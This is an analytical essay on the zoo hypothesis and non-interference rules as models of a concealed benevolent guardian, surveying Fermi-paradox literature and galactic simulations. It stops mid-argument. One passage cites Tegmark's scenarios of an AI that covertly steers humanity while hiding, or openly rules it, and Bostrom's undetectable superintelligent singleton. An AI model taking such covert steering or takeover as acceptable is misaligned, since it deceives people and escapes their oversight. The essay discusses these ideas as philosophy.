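# The zoo hypothesis and non-interference directives as models for a concealed protector

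## What the zoo hypothesis, the planetarium and prime directives propose

The zoo hypothesis proposes that technologically advanced beings elsewhere in the galaxy know of humanity and deliberately avoid being noticed. The radio astronomer John Ball put it forward in 1973 to explain why nobody has found any sign of such beings. In 2001 the science-fiction writer Stephen Baxter suggested, in his planetarium hypothesis, that the empty sky might be an artificial display. The space travelers of the television series *Star Trek*, which began in 1966, have a Prime Directive, a rule against interfering with less advanced societies. In all three ideas, a powerful party knows about a weaker one and hides the truth from it. This makes them useful for thinking about a concealed protector, or guardian, which is a far more capable intelligence that wishes a population well and hides its existence from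 them.

### The silence in the sky

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the expectation that extraterrestrial civilizations are common and the absence of any sign of them. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked his lunch companions at Los Alamos in 1950 where everybody was. A character in a 1686 dialogue by the French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle had already objected that if the Moon had inhabitants, they would have come here by now. *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (Crawford, 2026) sets out the modern reasoning. Planets are common, the same physics and chemistry hold throughout the observable universe, and life appeared early in Earth's history. Technology took much longer, about 4 billion years, which might suggest that it is rare even where life is common. But the Galaxy's rocky planets are on average about 7 billion years old,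 while the Earth is 4.5 billion years old. If life is common and technology usually takes about as long as it did here, other technological societies should have an average head start of 2.5 billion years. Yet we know that none has taken over the Earth, because humans would not be here with their own evolutionary history intact if one had.

Crawford considers only two answers viable: either such societies are very rare or have never existed, or they exist and are hiding.

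### The three proposals

Ball set out the second answer in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), a three-page paper in *Icarus*. He suggested that extraterrestrials may have set humanity aside "as part of a wilderness area or zoo", much as people set aside nature reserves. He described the perfect zoo as one whose animals "do not interact with, and are unaware of, their zookeepers" (quoted in Felton, 2022, *The Laboratory Hypothesis*). He predicted that humans would never find the keepers, because they do not want to be found and have the technology to stay hidden. He also mentioned a variant that he called "morbid and grotesque", in which humanity is the subject of a laboratory experiment.

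In *The Planetarium Hypothesis*, Baxter (2001) supposed that humans may live in an artificial universe, perhaps a kind of virtual-reality planetarium, whose designers want the real universe to look empty. This goes further than Ball's zoo hypothesis, in which the keepers only stay out of sight, because Baxter's designers create what humans observe. Baxter also estimated how much energy this would take.

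A prime directive is a standing rule that forbids a more advanced society to interfere with a less advanced one. In *Star Trek*, crews who visit a society that has not yet developed faster-than-light travel must not reveal who they are, mention other worlds or meddle in its development. The stated purpose is to protect people from technology, knowledge and values they are not ready for, though captains in the series often break the rule. Nobody offers the *Star Trek* rule as an explanation of why we see no sign of aliens.

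### Hiding and acting

Whether the powerful party hides and whether it acts are separate questions that are easy to confuse. A being could reveal itself and then do nothing, or stay hidden and do a great deal. *A direct communication proposal to test the Zoo Hypothesis* (2015) combines the two in one sentence: civilizations able to reach humanity have decided not to disturb us "or even make their existence known to us".

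In *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, Ball (1985) later sorted the possible answers to Fermi's question into ten categories, from no other civilizations to an omnipotent god. He kept the name zoo hypothesis for the two categories in which extraterrestrials study humanity inconspicuously, "but not dabbling". He put extraterrestrials who study humanity and occasionally dabble in its affairs in a separate category, and those who run the Earth as an experiment in another.

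Crossing the question of hiding with the question of acting gives four policies.

| | It leaves human affairs alone | It changes what happens |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans know it exists** | Open abstaining | Open rule |
| **Humans do not know it exists** | Hidden abstaining | Covert steering |

Abstaining means watching without affecting what happens. Covert steering means changing what happens while hiding that anyone did so.

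To see the differences, suppose a guardian has watched the Earth for centuries and now sees that a new virus is about to pass from a bat to the people of a market town. It foresees an epidemic that will kill ten million people, which it could prevent with almost no effort or risk to itself.

Under open abstaining, people know that the guardian exists and never intervenes. They can beg it for a vaccine, and it will refuse. Ten million people die, and the survivors know the guardian could have prevented the deaths. They also knew beforehand that they could rely only on their own doctors, and could prepare for that.

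If the guardian stays hidden and abstains, the virus spreads as it would with no guardian, and the same ten million people die. Afterward, official investigators look for human mistakes, because nobody suspects that anyone else could have helped.

A guardian that steers covertly might kill the bat in its cave before anyone comes near. The epidemic never starts, and nobody learns that they were protected. Or the guardian might wait and work through people, for example by leaving a misfiled sample where a virologist will find it. She develops a vaccine in time and gets the credit. Most of the ten million live either way, but only the second method involves arranging what a particular person believes and does.

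Under open rule, the guardian announces the danger, closes the roads out of town and orders everyone to take a vaccine that it supplies. The outbreak ends within weeks. People know the guardian intervened and can thank or resent it, but they cannot refuse the vaccine.

In his book *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark described versions of both active policies, with an artificial intelligence as the guardian. According to the summary in *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), Tegmark's "protector god" steers covertly, intervening only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control over their own destiny and hiding well enough that many doubt it exists. Under his "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that the AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. Tegmark's "zookeeper" differs from Ball's despite the name, because the humans it keeps feel like zoo animals and lament their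 fate, while the animals in Ball's perfect zoo never find out that they have a keeper.

The four policies are extremes, and a guardian's policy could fall between them. A guardian that publicly warned of the virus and left the response to humans would have acted without ruling anyone. Tegmark's "gatekeeper" interferes only as much as it must to prevent the creation of another superintelligence, so it would presumably let the epidemic run. Baxter's planetarium is the hardest to place. Its designers could leave life on Earth to take its own course, and they might do nothing about the epidemic. But by deciding what astronomers see, they covertly steer what people believe and attempt.

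### Using the ideas as models

Ball and Baxter wanted to explain an observation, and the writers of *Star Trek* needed dilemmas for their captains. None of them set out to analyze a guardian, but their ideas can still serve as models, meaning simplified situations with stated assumptions from which one can work out what else would have to be true. Here, a strong party knows of a weaker one and stays hidden. Without assuming that a concealed protector exists, one can use this situation to test whether the idea is coherent: whether such a being would have a reason to hide, whether it could stay hidden, and how its conduct would look morally.

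Nielsen (2015) took a similar approach in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment*. He imagined one alien expedition surveying the Earth after a nuclear war had ended civilization in 1962, and another surveying it about fifty years later with civilization intact, and asked what each would conclude. He conceded that nobody knows what would motivate the visitors, and thought the most anyone can do for now is list possible motives and try to weight them.

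To serve as a model of a protector, the zoo hypothesis needs an assumption of goodwill, which Ball did not make. His extraterrestrials must be inconspicuous, but they need not be kind. "Benign may not be quite the right word", he wrote in 1985. He inferred only that humans are worth more to them alive or are not much in their way, since they could squash humanity and have not. Hidden watchers can also be hostile, as in the opening of H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, quoted by Nielsen, in which Martians study the Earth unnoticed while they plan to invade it.

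The number of watchers may also change. Ball's explanation allows for many civilizations, and any one of them could end the silence by making contact. It therefore assumes uniformity of motive, meaning that every civilization able to make contact chooses not to. People who imagine a protector usually imagine one being in charge, an arrangement the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. Bostrom adds that if the agency were a superintelligent machine, its presence might be "virtually undetectable" in the daily dealings of those who live under it.

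The moral questions also require a distinction between doing harm, which means bringing it about, and allowing harm, which means failing to prevent it. A guardian that released the virus would do harm, and one that watched it spread would allow harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* illustrates the distinction with two cases from the philosopher James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there.

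Domination is being subject to someone else's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not they ever use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) gives the example of a slaver who leaves the enslaved alone but could interfere whenever he liked, which on this view is enough to compromise their freedom. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that people can be dominated without knowing it and may learn of it only afterward, though the dominating party must know it has the power. He counts deception as interference, along with removing someone's options and making credible threats.

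### What each kind of evidence can bear on

Nobody has confirmed a case of a concealed protector, so all the evidence is indirect and comes from largely unrelated fields.

There are only theoretical arguments about why such a being would hide. A good argument can establish that some motive for hiding makes sense, but not that any actual being has it.

Other kinds of work also bear on whether the being could stay hidden. Modelers can scatter civilizations across a simulated galaxy and count how often they all come under one rule, though the count depends on assumptions about how civilizations arise and spread. Physicists can calculate how much energy a false sky would require, which limits what could be built under known physics. Astronomers can search, but only some versions of the zoo hypothesis imply anything they could look for. *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar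 System* (2011) classes a version as testable if alien technology sits unnoticed somewhere like the asteroid belt, and as untestable if an advanced civilization deliberately conceals itself. Ball thought that future observations could refute his hypothesis but never confirm it.

Fiction is useful because writers have applied rules of non-interference to many hard cases and found conflicts that are not obvious from a short statement of the rule, but it is not evidence of what extraterrestrials do. History provides real cases where governments adopted policies of leaving isolated peoples alone, and historians can study what happened to those peoples. How far these lessons apply to a guardian is uncertain, because no government has had a guardian's foresight or its power to prevent harm with almost no effort.

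Psychologists can test how people judge someone who stands by, and how they respond to influence they did not notice at the time. These experiments show how humans react, mostly to other humans. Whether those reactions are correct is a question for moral philosophers, who can check a principle for consistency and test it against cases. Most of their cases, like the one in the bathtub, involve people of roughly equal power, so a philosopher who applies them to a guardian has to argue that the difference in power does not matter, or explain how it does.

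## Why theorists think an advanced intelligence would hide

### Ball's argument

Ball's 1973 argument rests mostly on analogies with the Earth. According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII*, he assumed that life arises wherever conditions suit it and that such places are common. He reasoned that human civilization developed so quickly that few others are likely to be at the same stage now. Most inhabited worlds would be far behind ours, and the civilizations that had survived would be far ahead, "perhaps comparable to what will be on earth a few million years hence".

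In a passage that Felton quotes, Ball reasoned by analogy with the Earth that most civilizations that fell behind in technology would be "engulfed and destroyed, tamed, or perhaps assimilated". Only the most advanced ones matter, then, because they would be "in some sense, in control of the universe". But they might leave others alone, out of reverence for life or a wish not to cause harm, as humans already do with wildlife reserves and some isolated peoples. The best reserve would be Ball's perfect zoo, where the animals don't suspect that they have keepers. Keepers with a few million years' head start could build one, so humans should expect to see no sign of them, and so far they have seen none.

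Ball argues from human history that the most advanced civilizations end up in charge, since strong societies have taken over weak ones. He suggests that they might still spare us, because strong societies have also set aside wilderness. Humans have done both, so we can't tell from the analogy alone which to expect.

Setting an area aside also doesn't require hiding from its inhabitants. Rangers in a wildlife park drive in full view of the elephants, and the park still works because it depends on people not shooting, farming or building there. People hide from animals mainly to watch behavior that their presence would disturb. An advanced intelligence could leave humanity alone without hiding, so several theorists have proposed further reasons why it might hide.

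### Where watching becomes interference

Ball's ten categories of 1985 run roughly from no alien interest in humanity to a great deal.

| Category | What it supposes |
|---|---|
| 1 | No other civilizations exist, or humanity is the most advanced |
| 2 | Others exist but are primitive and do not know of us |
| 3 | Others are at about our level and suspect that we might be here |
| 4 | Advanced civilizations know of us and would like to talk, if they could attract our attention |
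| 5 | They know of us and do not care |
| 6 | A few of their scientists study us discreetly |
| 7 | They study us in some detail, but inconspicuously |
| 8 | They study us and occasionally dabble in our affairs |
| 9 | We are an experiment in their laboratory |
| 10 | An omnipotent, supernatural god exists |

The zoo hypothesis covers categories 6 and 7. Ball placed everything from category 8 onward outside science, partly because nobody could trust an experiment if someone might be interfering with the world. A concealed protector that never acts fits the zoo hypothesis, but one that secretly deflects even a single asteroid falls in category 8 or higher.

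Category 5 is the zoo hypothesis's closest rival because it predicts the same silence without anyone hiding. In a version he revised in 2004, Ball compared us to ants in a jungle, who may be unaware of people because no person has ever walked by. He noted that hiding implies more interest: "this means that they care about us, else why bother to hide?" Euronews (2019) raises the same point as a difficulty, since life on Earth would have to be important enough to dictate the behavior of societies millions or billions of years ahead of us.

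Ball leaned toward category 6, which partly answers this objection. He compared humanity to a species of army ant that the biologist E. O. Wilson knows and cares about but Bill Clinton does not. A few specialists could hide from their subjects even if the rest of their society did not care, but everyone else able to reach us would also have to stay quiet, whether from indifference or for another reason.

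### Waiting until humanity is ready

The Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who died in 1935, thought that more advanced beings were leaving humanity alone to give it time to mature. Later writers differ on what maturity would mean. Felton mentions a technological threshold, or a political one such as humans no longer trying to destroy each other. Universe Today describes watchers who wait until a young species can cope with the cultural, social and psychological impact of contact.

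Such watchers need to hide only if they think the news of their existence would itself be harmful, say by persuading people that their own efforts were pointless. If the danger lay only in our getting powerful machines too early, the watchers could live openly among us and decline to share the machines.

Ball doubted that contact would destroy human culture. He argued in 1985 that real cultural interaction requires societies close enough in development to exchange ideas, and that the galaxy may contain none close enough to ours. By 2004 he thought that humans were about as likely to join a galactic community as oysters were to join the human one. If he was right, an intelligence waiting for humans to mature would have to wait a very long time.

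Watchers who are waiting for humanity to mature would have a reason to rescue it in secret, since a species that dies out never matures. They would end their silence once they judged humanity ready.

Brin's survey of explanations, *The 'Great Silence'* (1983), includes a gentler form of the same idea. An early and noble species might have taught later spacefarers to respect the hidden potential of life. The silence would then be like that of a nursery, where adults "speak softly, lest they disturb the infant's extravagant and colourful time of dreaming" (closing words reprinted in Science Frontiers, *The 'great silence'*, 1984). Brin offered this only as a possibility. The explanations he found wholly consistent with observation were grimmer, and included robotic probes that destroy any species soon after it discovers radio. The nursery image also describes restraint more than concealment,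 since a baby usually knows that the adults are there.

Brin's *Xenology* defines a nursery world as a planet with a stable biosphere in which intelligence can slowly evolve. He guesses that life needs about three billion years to become complex enough for that. Settlers would probably prevent a planet from evolving its own intelligent species for as long as they stayed, so spacefarers who valued nursery worlds would keep off them. For almost all of Earth's history, they would not have needed to hide, because nobody here could have noticed them.

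Observers would need to hide for a much shorter time than they would need to refrain from interfering. *Galactic 'Nature Preserves' over Deep Time* (2024), an essay on the astronomy blog Centauri Dreams, suggests that a zoo might come into existence only when the species inside becomes able to detect its observers. Amri Wandel of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem has argued along similar lines. If extraterrestrials care mainly about technological societies, they would need to enforce non-interference for only a few thousand years, perhaps a few hundred, according to Centauri Dreams' *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024).

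### Keeping a source of knowledge unspoiled

Other theorists suppose that the watchers want to learn something from us. In *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, Kuiper and Morris (1977) reasoned that nuclear fusion could drive ships at a tenth of the speed of light, fast enough for a civilization to spread through the galaxy in a small fraction of the galaxy's age. They concluded that the galaxy is either essentially empty of technological civilizations or extensively colonized. If it is colonized, somebody has presumably noticed the Earth, and the silence must be deliberate.

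They also gave a reason for it, warning that complete contact, in which a superior civilization made its knowledge available, "would abort [our] further development". Ball quoted this with approval and said he would rather do research than be a perpetual pupil. Brin's 1983 survey describes a loss to the watchers instead, since making humans consumers of information too soon would spoil humans as suppliers later.

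An intelligence that wants humans to make their own discoveries has a reason to withhold its knowledge, but it could still reveal that it exists. It would have to hide only if the bare knowledge that someone has the answers would change what humans go on to discover. That might happen, since a physicist who knew that a finished theory existed somewhere could reasonably spend her career trying to get hold of it. Secret rescue would be compatible with this motive, because secretly deflecting an asteroid would teach humans no physics. The silence could end once humans had made enough discoveries of their own to have something to trade.

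In 1987 Martyn Fogg, a British writer on planetary engineering, extended the idea from human discoveries to whole biospheres. Under his interdict hypothesis, the civilizations that settled the galaxy value information and have put planets with life off limits because they regard them as irreplaceable sources of it. But an interdict only bans entry, so these civilizations could obey it without hiding. The ban also has no obvious end, because a living planet keeps producing new species.

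Deardorff, Haisch and colleagues suggest that advanced civilizations may value knowledge from "uncontaminated species" more than direct communication, which would explain why they stay hidden. An anthropologist who wants to learn how a people explains the stars would influence their answers if she told them she came from one. If contamination is the concern, simply knowing that watchers exist could change how humans behave and ruin the data. A rescue could ruin it too, even if nobody noticed, because the watchers would no longer be recording what humans do when left to themselves.

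The same paper argues that some evidence of such visitors might turn up in high-quality UFO reports, so the hiding would be imperfect. James Deardorff, an atmospheric scientist, had already proposed in the 1980s that the imperfection might be intentional. Under what he called a leaky embargo, the visitors forbid open contact but let some people receive hints that are too ambiguous to persuade scientists or governments, and the public gradually gets used to the idea. A guardian could then stop hiding without causing a sudden shock. The embargo also makes the hypothesis very hard to test, because we would expect doubtful sightings whether or not there were visitors.

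### Containing a dangerous species

Brin's survey also mentions that others may have quarantined humanity because they consider it dangerous. According to Centauri Dreams, it is hard to imagine how we could threaten an established galactic order. That seems fair, since we have not yet sent anyone beyond the Moon. A quarantine makes more sense if others are worried about what humans might become.

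In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson argued that if much older civilizations exist and the galaxy still looks untouched, something must have kept them from spreading through it and remaking it. He proposed that they have a rule against expansion. A single newcomer could undo that rule by settling the galaxy, so its enforcers would want to be present wherever a species was close to building starships. In a similar scenario in Centauri Dreams, civilizations that reach a certain level are either allowed to continue outward or made to stagnate "by clandestine means".

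People who enforce a limit usually announce it, because most people comply once they know about it, as drivers do when they see a speed limit sign. Secrecy helps if the subjects would resist, because they cannot plan to evade a limit they have not noticed. Hanson's aliens combine the two approaches, showing themselves just enough to impress humans while hiding details that humans might dislike.

An enforcer of this kind has no reason to rescue anyone, because human extinction would permanently solve its problem. If it prefers us alive, it must have some other motive as well. Its surveillance may also continue indefinitely. Tsiolkovsky's patient elders might see a first starship as a sign that humanity had grown up, while Hanson's enforcers would see it as the offense they came to prevent.

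Fear of deadly probes does call for complete concealment. Brin points out that if such probes are at large in the galaxy, any civilization has reason to be careful about leaking radio waves. But a civilization hiding from probes is hiding from everybody, and may not know that humans exist.

### When humanity faces extinction

A watcher that wants information and one that wants people to do well could behave identically until humanity neared extinction, when they would act differently. In ordinary times, both might leave human affairs alone, the first to avoid distorting its data and the second because it believes people do best when they run their own lives.

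In *What Role Will Extraterrestrials Play In Humanity's Future?*, the Canadian futurist Allen Tough compares humanity to a toddler about to run into a busy street, whom any adult would grab first and teach later. He imagines a team of extraterrestrials that monitors the Earth unobtrusively and acts only to prevent an ultimate catastrophe. If an all-out nuclear war were about to begin, the team might jam the launch signals, send the code that countermands them, or influence the minds of world leaders just before they gave the order. It could also nudge a comet off course long before any astronomer saw where it was heading.

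Suppose missiles are about to be launched in a war that nobody will survive. A watcher that cares about people would stop the war, secretly if it can, but one that collects knowledge would first have to work out whether stopping it is worthwhile. A rescue would preserve whatever humanity might still discover. It would also spoil an undisturbed record, including the record of how a civilization ends, which may be rare and valuable. The more of humanity's libraries and genomes the watcher has already copied, the less it would lose by letting the war happen.

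A watcher that values the biosphere could worry even less about human extinction. Brin observes in *Xenology* that humans could wipe themselves out without ending Earth's ability to produce intelligent life. Small mammals gave rise to one intelligent species after the dinosaurs died, and could probably do so again.

Even a benevolent intelligence might not intervene, depending on what it wants to protect. Tough held mock meetings of extraterrestrials to generate ideas, and one speaker's compassion was "very long-term", concerned with humanity's ultimate destination. This speaker would not interfere with humans "unless they are about to eliminate all human life and culture". Tough therefore thought that his rescue team might stand back from a nuclear war if it expected a handful of people and some basic knowledge to survive. Such a being would protect the species while letting billions of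 people die. Another speaker valued young civilizations' independence above their survival and wanted to let them develop freely "even to the point of making an enormous or fatal error".

Tough expected extraterrestrials to be kind but not devoted. He thought that if humanity destroyed itself, they might be about as upset as humans would be if all the whales died out or an earthquake sent Toronto to the bottom of Lake Ontario.

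### Whether these motives are only human ones

Tough held two of his mock meetings alone at home with a tape recorder, playing every part. For the others, he asked about forty undergraduates and ten graduate students at the University of Toronto to speak as extraterrestrials, which they did "with remarkable ease". That ease is a reason for suspicion because it suggests that the students were drawing on their own values, as people generally have when imagining alien minds.

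In *Imagining the Alien*, the Caltech astronomer Djorgovski (2025) traces the habit of imagining other beings as like ourselves from the Greek gods, who quarreled and schemed like their worshippers, to H. G. Wells's Martians, who behaved like the imperialists of his time. In the early days of radio, Tesla, Edison and Marconi all thought they had picked up signals from Mars, at frequencies that cannot pass through the Earth's ionosphere. Djorgovski concludes that we can learn a good deal about human culture from these ideas but very little about aliens, who may have no interest in us or be beyond our understanding. Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, similarly complain that many discussions of contact assume a scenario based on the author's own hopes and fears.

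Djorgovski does not discuss the zoo hypothesis, but his criticism fits it. The keepers it imagines resemble park wardens, nursery staff, anthropologists and quarantine officers, all familiar to a twentieth-century scientist. The motive Kuiper and Morris propose looks especially familiar, since it assumes that the most advanced beings in the galaxy are concerned with the conditions for original research. Ball is harder to accuse of wishful thinking. In 1973 he called his own hypothesis "pessimistic and psychologically unpleasant" and said it would be nicer to believe that extraterrestrials wanted to talk, but by 1985 he described it as appealing.

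Lane (2025), in *The extraterrestrial hypothesis*, responds to the objection that nobody would cross space to the Earth only to hide from us by arguing that it overlooks some possible motives and means. The best reply starts from goals that almost any capable agent would have, whatever its biology or history. *The Extraterrestrial Hypothesis*, a manuscript of the same paper, argues that all rational agents have reason to preserve themselves and acquire resources, which in turn gives them reason to remove threats to their existence and gather information. Nielsen reaches part of the same conclusion differently, arguing that anyone able to observe the Earth from space must have developed something like science, and with it the practice of observing under controlled conditions.

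This reply works better for some motives than for others. An agent that wants to survive has a reason to find out what humans are doing and to stop them if they become dangerous, and it may learn more if they do not know they are being watched. But wanting to survive does not give it a reason to save them from a comet. The charge of anthropomorphism is therefore fairly weak against theories in which the watcher collects knowledge or enforces limits. Tsiolkovsky's patience and Brin's nursery, which would make the watcher a protector, depend on kindness, which nobody has derived from the general nature of intelligent agents.

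## Computer models of whether every civilization would comply

The zoo hypothesis depends on every civilization having the same motive to hide, whatever that motive is, because a single message or visit would end the silence. Several astronomers have therefore used computer models to ask whether the civilizations of a galaxy could ever have come to share a rule about contact.

### One dissenter is enough

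If 100 civilizations could contact the Earth, and each independently had a 99 percent chance of keeping quiet, the chance that all of them would keep quiet would be 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 0.37. It is therefore more likely than not that at least one would have made contact. The result changes quickly with the number of civilizations and with each one's chance of keeping quiet.

| Civilizations | Each complies with probability 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
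|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.00003 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.00004 | 0.37 |

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) raises this difficulty for every explanation that relies on how aliens behave, whether they hide or destroy themselves. Even if 99 percent of civilizations destroyed themselves, the survivors would still leave us with the paradox.

Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the civilizations decide independently. If they all take their rule from the same source, and there is a 99 percent chance that this source favors silence, then there is a 99 percent chance that all of them stay silent, however many there are. So the zoo hypothesis needs something that makes their decisions correlated.

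Every civilization might comply if advanced minds end up alike. *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos* (2020) proposes that the intelligences that matter are artificial and stay silent as a side effect of using their resources efficiently. That would address what the paper considers the zoo hypothesis's main weakness, that a single species could break the silence. But a machine that is silent for efficiency is not deliberately hiding, and it has no evident reason to protect us. The paper also allows for a deliberate version, in which an artificial intelligence leaves humans alone because they may build another one whose algorithms differ usefully from its own. That motive is closer to a zookeeper's, but it is much less obvious that every such machine would have it.

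The other candidate is a shared history. In what the radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell called the galactic club, the first communicating society contacts each newcomer by radio or probe and teaches it the rules. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2024) describes how the rules then become fixed as each new society follows the precedent set by earlier ones. The models mostly test this idea because it depends on distances and dates, which a computer can simulate.

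### The first civilization's head start

Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, asked how long the first civilization might have been alone in the Galaxy. He drew each simulated civilization's arrival time at random from a bell curve and measured the gap between the first two arrivals. Because very few arrivals fall at the edges of a bell curve, the first two are usually much further apart than consecutive arrivals near the middle. In some runs, the first civilization was alone for up to 300 million years.

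Light crosses the Galaxy in roughly 100,000 years. A civilization with that much of a lead over all others could have broadcast its customs everywhere, or left a probe at every promising star, before anyone else could listen. If it favored leaving young worlds alone, every later civilization would have developed with that rule already in place.

The lead matters only if the first civilization or its machines lasted until the second one appeared. If the first died out after a million years and left no working machines, 299 million years of silence would have followed. Hair's simulation shows that there could have been time to set a norm, but whether the norm would have passed from one civilization to the next depends on where they were.

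### When the norm arrives too late

The astronomer Duncan Forgan added the distances. In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan, 2011), he put the civilizations in order of arrival and asked of each neighboring pair whether the earlier one could have influenced the later one from the start. His test is the quantity

H = c²(Δt)² − d²

where Δt is the time between the two arrivals, d is the distance between the two home planets and c is the speed of light. A civilization "arrives" when it builds its first radio telescope or something equivalent. The first term is the square of how far light travels between the two arrivals, and the second is the square of how far it has to go. If H is positive, the older civilization's signals get there before the younger one can listen. If H is negative, the younger civilization has started listening,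 and perhaps formed its own views on contact, before it can hear from the older one. Nothing travels faster than light, so no other method could have delivered the norm in time.

Suppose two civilizations are 20,000 light-years apart and the second arises 10,000 years after the first. Light travels one light-year per year, so H is 10,000² − 20,000², or minus 300 million square light-years. When the second civilization switches on its radio telescope, the first one's earliest message is still 10,000 light-years away. For the next 10,000 years, the second civilization can contact others without having heard of a rule against it.

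If the second civilization instead arises 50,000 years after the first, H is plus 2,100 million, and messages from the first reach its planet for 30,000 years before anyone there can receive them. But a ship traveling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 200,000 years, arriving 150,000 years after the second civilization arose. A norm that must be delivered in person is therefore much harder to pass on than one that can be sent by radio.

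Forgan first applied the test to a toy model, with civilizations scattered over a flat ring between about 23,000 and 29,000 light-years from the galactic center. He used Hair's bell curves for the arrival times, with 100 to 10,000 civilizations, and ran each of five versions 10,000 times. The first civilization's lead reached 2 billion years in one version. Even so, H kept switching between positive and negative from one pair to the next, and the chain of influence broke repeatedly.

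He then turned to a fuller model of the Galaxy, which gives simulated stars realistic masses, ages, positions and chemical compositions, assigns planets to some of them, and lets life develop by chance. He used 30 runs of this model. In a "Rare Earth" version, with strict conditions for complex life, the gaps between arrivals were as long as about 300 million years, yet every run contained at least one broken link. In a more crowded version, H was negative through most of the Galaxy's history, because having more civilizations shortened the gaps between arrivals and did not reduce the distances enough to compensate.

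There is a problem with Forgan's units. He measures distance in kiloparsecs, each about 3,260 light-years, and time in millions of years. He reads an H of about 2,000 as some 50 million years of advance broadcasting, which would be right only if light took a million years to cross one kiloparsec, about 300 times longer than it does. If the simulations used the same value, they counted many links as broken that real signals would have connected.

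At its true speed, light takes about 33,000 years to travel between two typical points in the toy model's ring, so a link breaks only when two successive civilizations arrive within about that time of each other. A rough calculation suggests that with 1,000 civilizations and the widest of the bell curves, about six links would still break in each run, but with 100 civilizations, more than nine runs in ten would have no breaks. Forgan's result therefore probably holds for a crowded galaxy but is doubtful for a sparse one.

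The test also defines a link strictly, comparing each civilization only with the one just before it. A newcomer that has not yet heard from its immediate predecessor may have been hearing from a much older society for a long time. Forgan concedes that a sufficiently long-lived early civilization could repair the chain wherever it broke, but he thinks that needing one weakens the zoo hypothesis, since nobody knows how long civilizations last. A rule that arrives late may still be useful. Humans have had radio telescopes for about a century, and we might well listen to advice about contact if we received some tomorrow.

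### One club or several cliques

A later paper, *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques* (Forgan 2016), dealt with part of this by counting groups instead of links. Its model gives each civilization a limited lifetime as well as an arrival time and a place in a somewhat wider ring. The earliest civilization leads the first group. The program checks every later civilization against this leader, and admits it if the leader's signal arrives before the newcomer emerges and both last long enough to communicate. The earliest civilization left out then leads a second group, and the process repeats until every civilization has a group. A single group would be a galactic club that could have a single policy on contact, while several groups would be cliques with separate policies.

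He ran every combination of settings 30 times. With lifetimes of 100,000 years, the best result was about three groups, give or take one. It required more than 1,000 civilizations, with about two-thirds of them arriving within a million years of the average (a standard deviation of one million years). When he spread the arrivals a hundred times more widely, every civilization was its own group until there were more than 300. Light takes about 65,000 years to cross the ring, so a society that lasts 100,000 years can be heard on the far side but will be gone before a reply arrives.

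A single club did form when civilizations lasted longer and arose close together in time. The paper gives three figures for the average lifetime needed with 500 civilizations: more than about 250,000 years in its results, more than a million in its conclusion, and several million in its abstract. Forgan considers the close timing unlikely, because something would have to synchronize evolution on planets tens of thousands of light-years apart. Some astronomers have suggested gamma-ray bursts, but even these could sterilize only part of the ring at a time.

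Hair's argument needs a long gap after the first civilization, while Forgan found that long gaps prevent a Galaxy-wide club from forming. They disagree because they assume different things about survival. Hair's first civilization has to survive the gap, so a longer gap gives it more time to spread its customs. Most of Forgan's civilizations die out, so a longer gap makes it more likely that none is left when the next one arises. Forgan adds that even one ancient, long-lived civilization would fail to unite the Galaxy. That is plausible if others arise soon afterward and too far away for its signals to have reached them, but it does not fit a civilization that has Hair's lead of 300 million years and is still broadcasting at the end of it.

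The grouping procedure also ignores messages that third parties pass along, and these could make a large difference. In *The contact frontier in Galactic civilization networks*, the astronomer Kohji Tsumura (2026) links any two civilizations that exist at the same time and are closer together than the distance light travels in one civilization's lifetime, which he sets at about 6,100 years in his main case. The largest network includes only 12 percent of civilizations if they are concentrated near the Sun's distance from the Galaxy's center, and 84 percent if they are concentrated in the outer disk. Even the second case leaves about 60 of the 382 civilizations outside the network, and the zoo hypothesis requires that there be none.

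*Spacetime contactability in Galactic civilization networks* (Tsumura, 2026), the next paper in the series, drops the requirement that civilizations exist at the same time. In its model, a message can keep traveling after its sender is gone, and any civilization that receives it relays it. A civilization that is already old when the message arrives has little time left to relay it, but one that emerges while the message is passing can relay it for its whole life. Chains of relays can therefore cross the Galaxy even if every civilization is short-lived. This requires the average civilization to have at most about 1.5 others active within range, compared with about 4.5 if only contemporaries can connect.

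This weakens Forgan's case, because a rule about contact could spread without a long-lived founder. But Tsumura assumes that everyone who receives a message forwards it, and if only half did, civilizations would have to be about twice as densely distributed. He also finds that when signals can be detected farther away than light travels in a civilization's lifetime, a society may hear from several others but complete less than one exchange on average. A rule could then spread as an instruction, but civilizations could not negotiate a treaty or ask a neighbor whether it was keeping to one.

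### The monocultural fallacy

A shared rule would also have to last, as the astrophysicist Michael Hart argued in 1975. He wrote that the imaginary inhabitants of Vega III might have had a good reason not to visit the Earth in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later could have felt differently, and so could the generations after that. We also couldn't infer anything about the inhabitants of Procyon IV or Altair IV from the Vegans' reasons.

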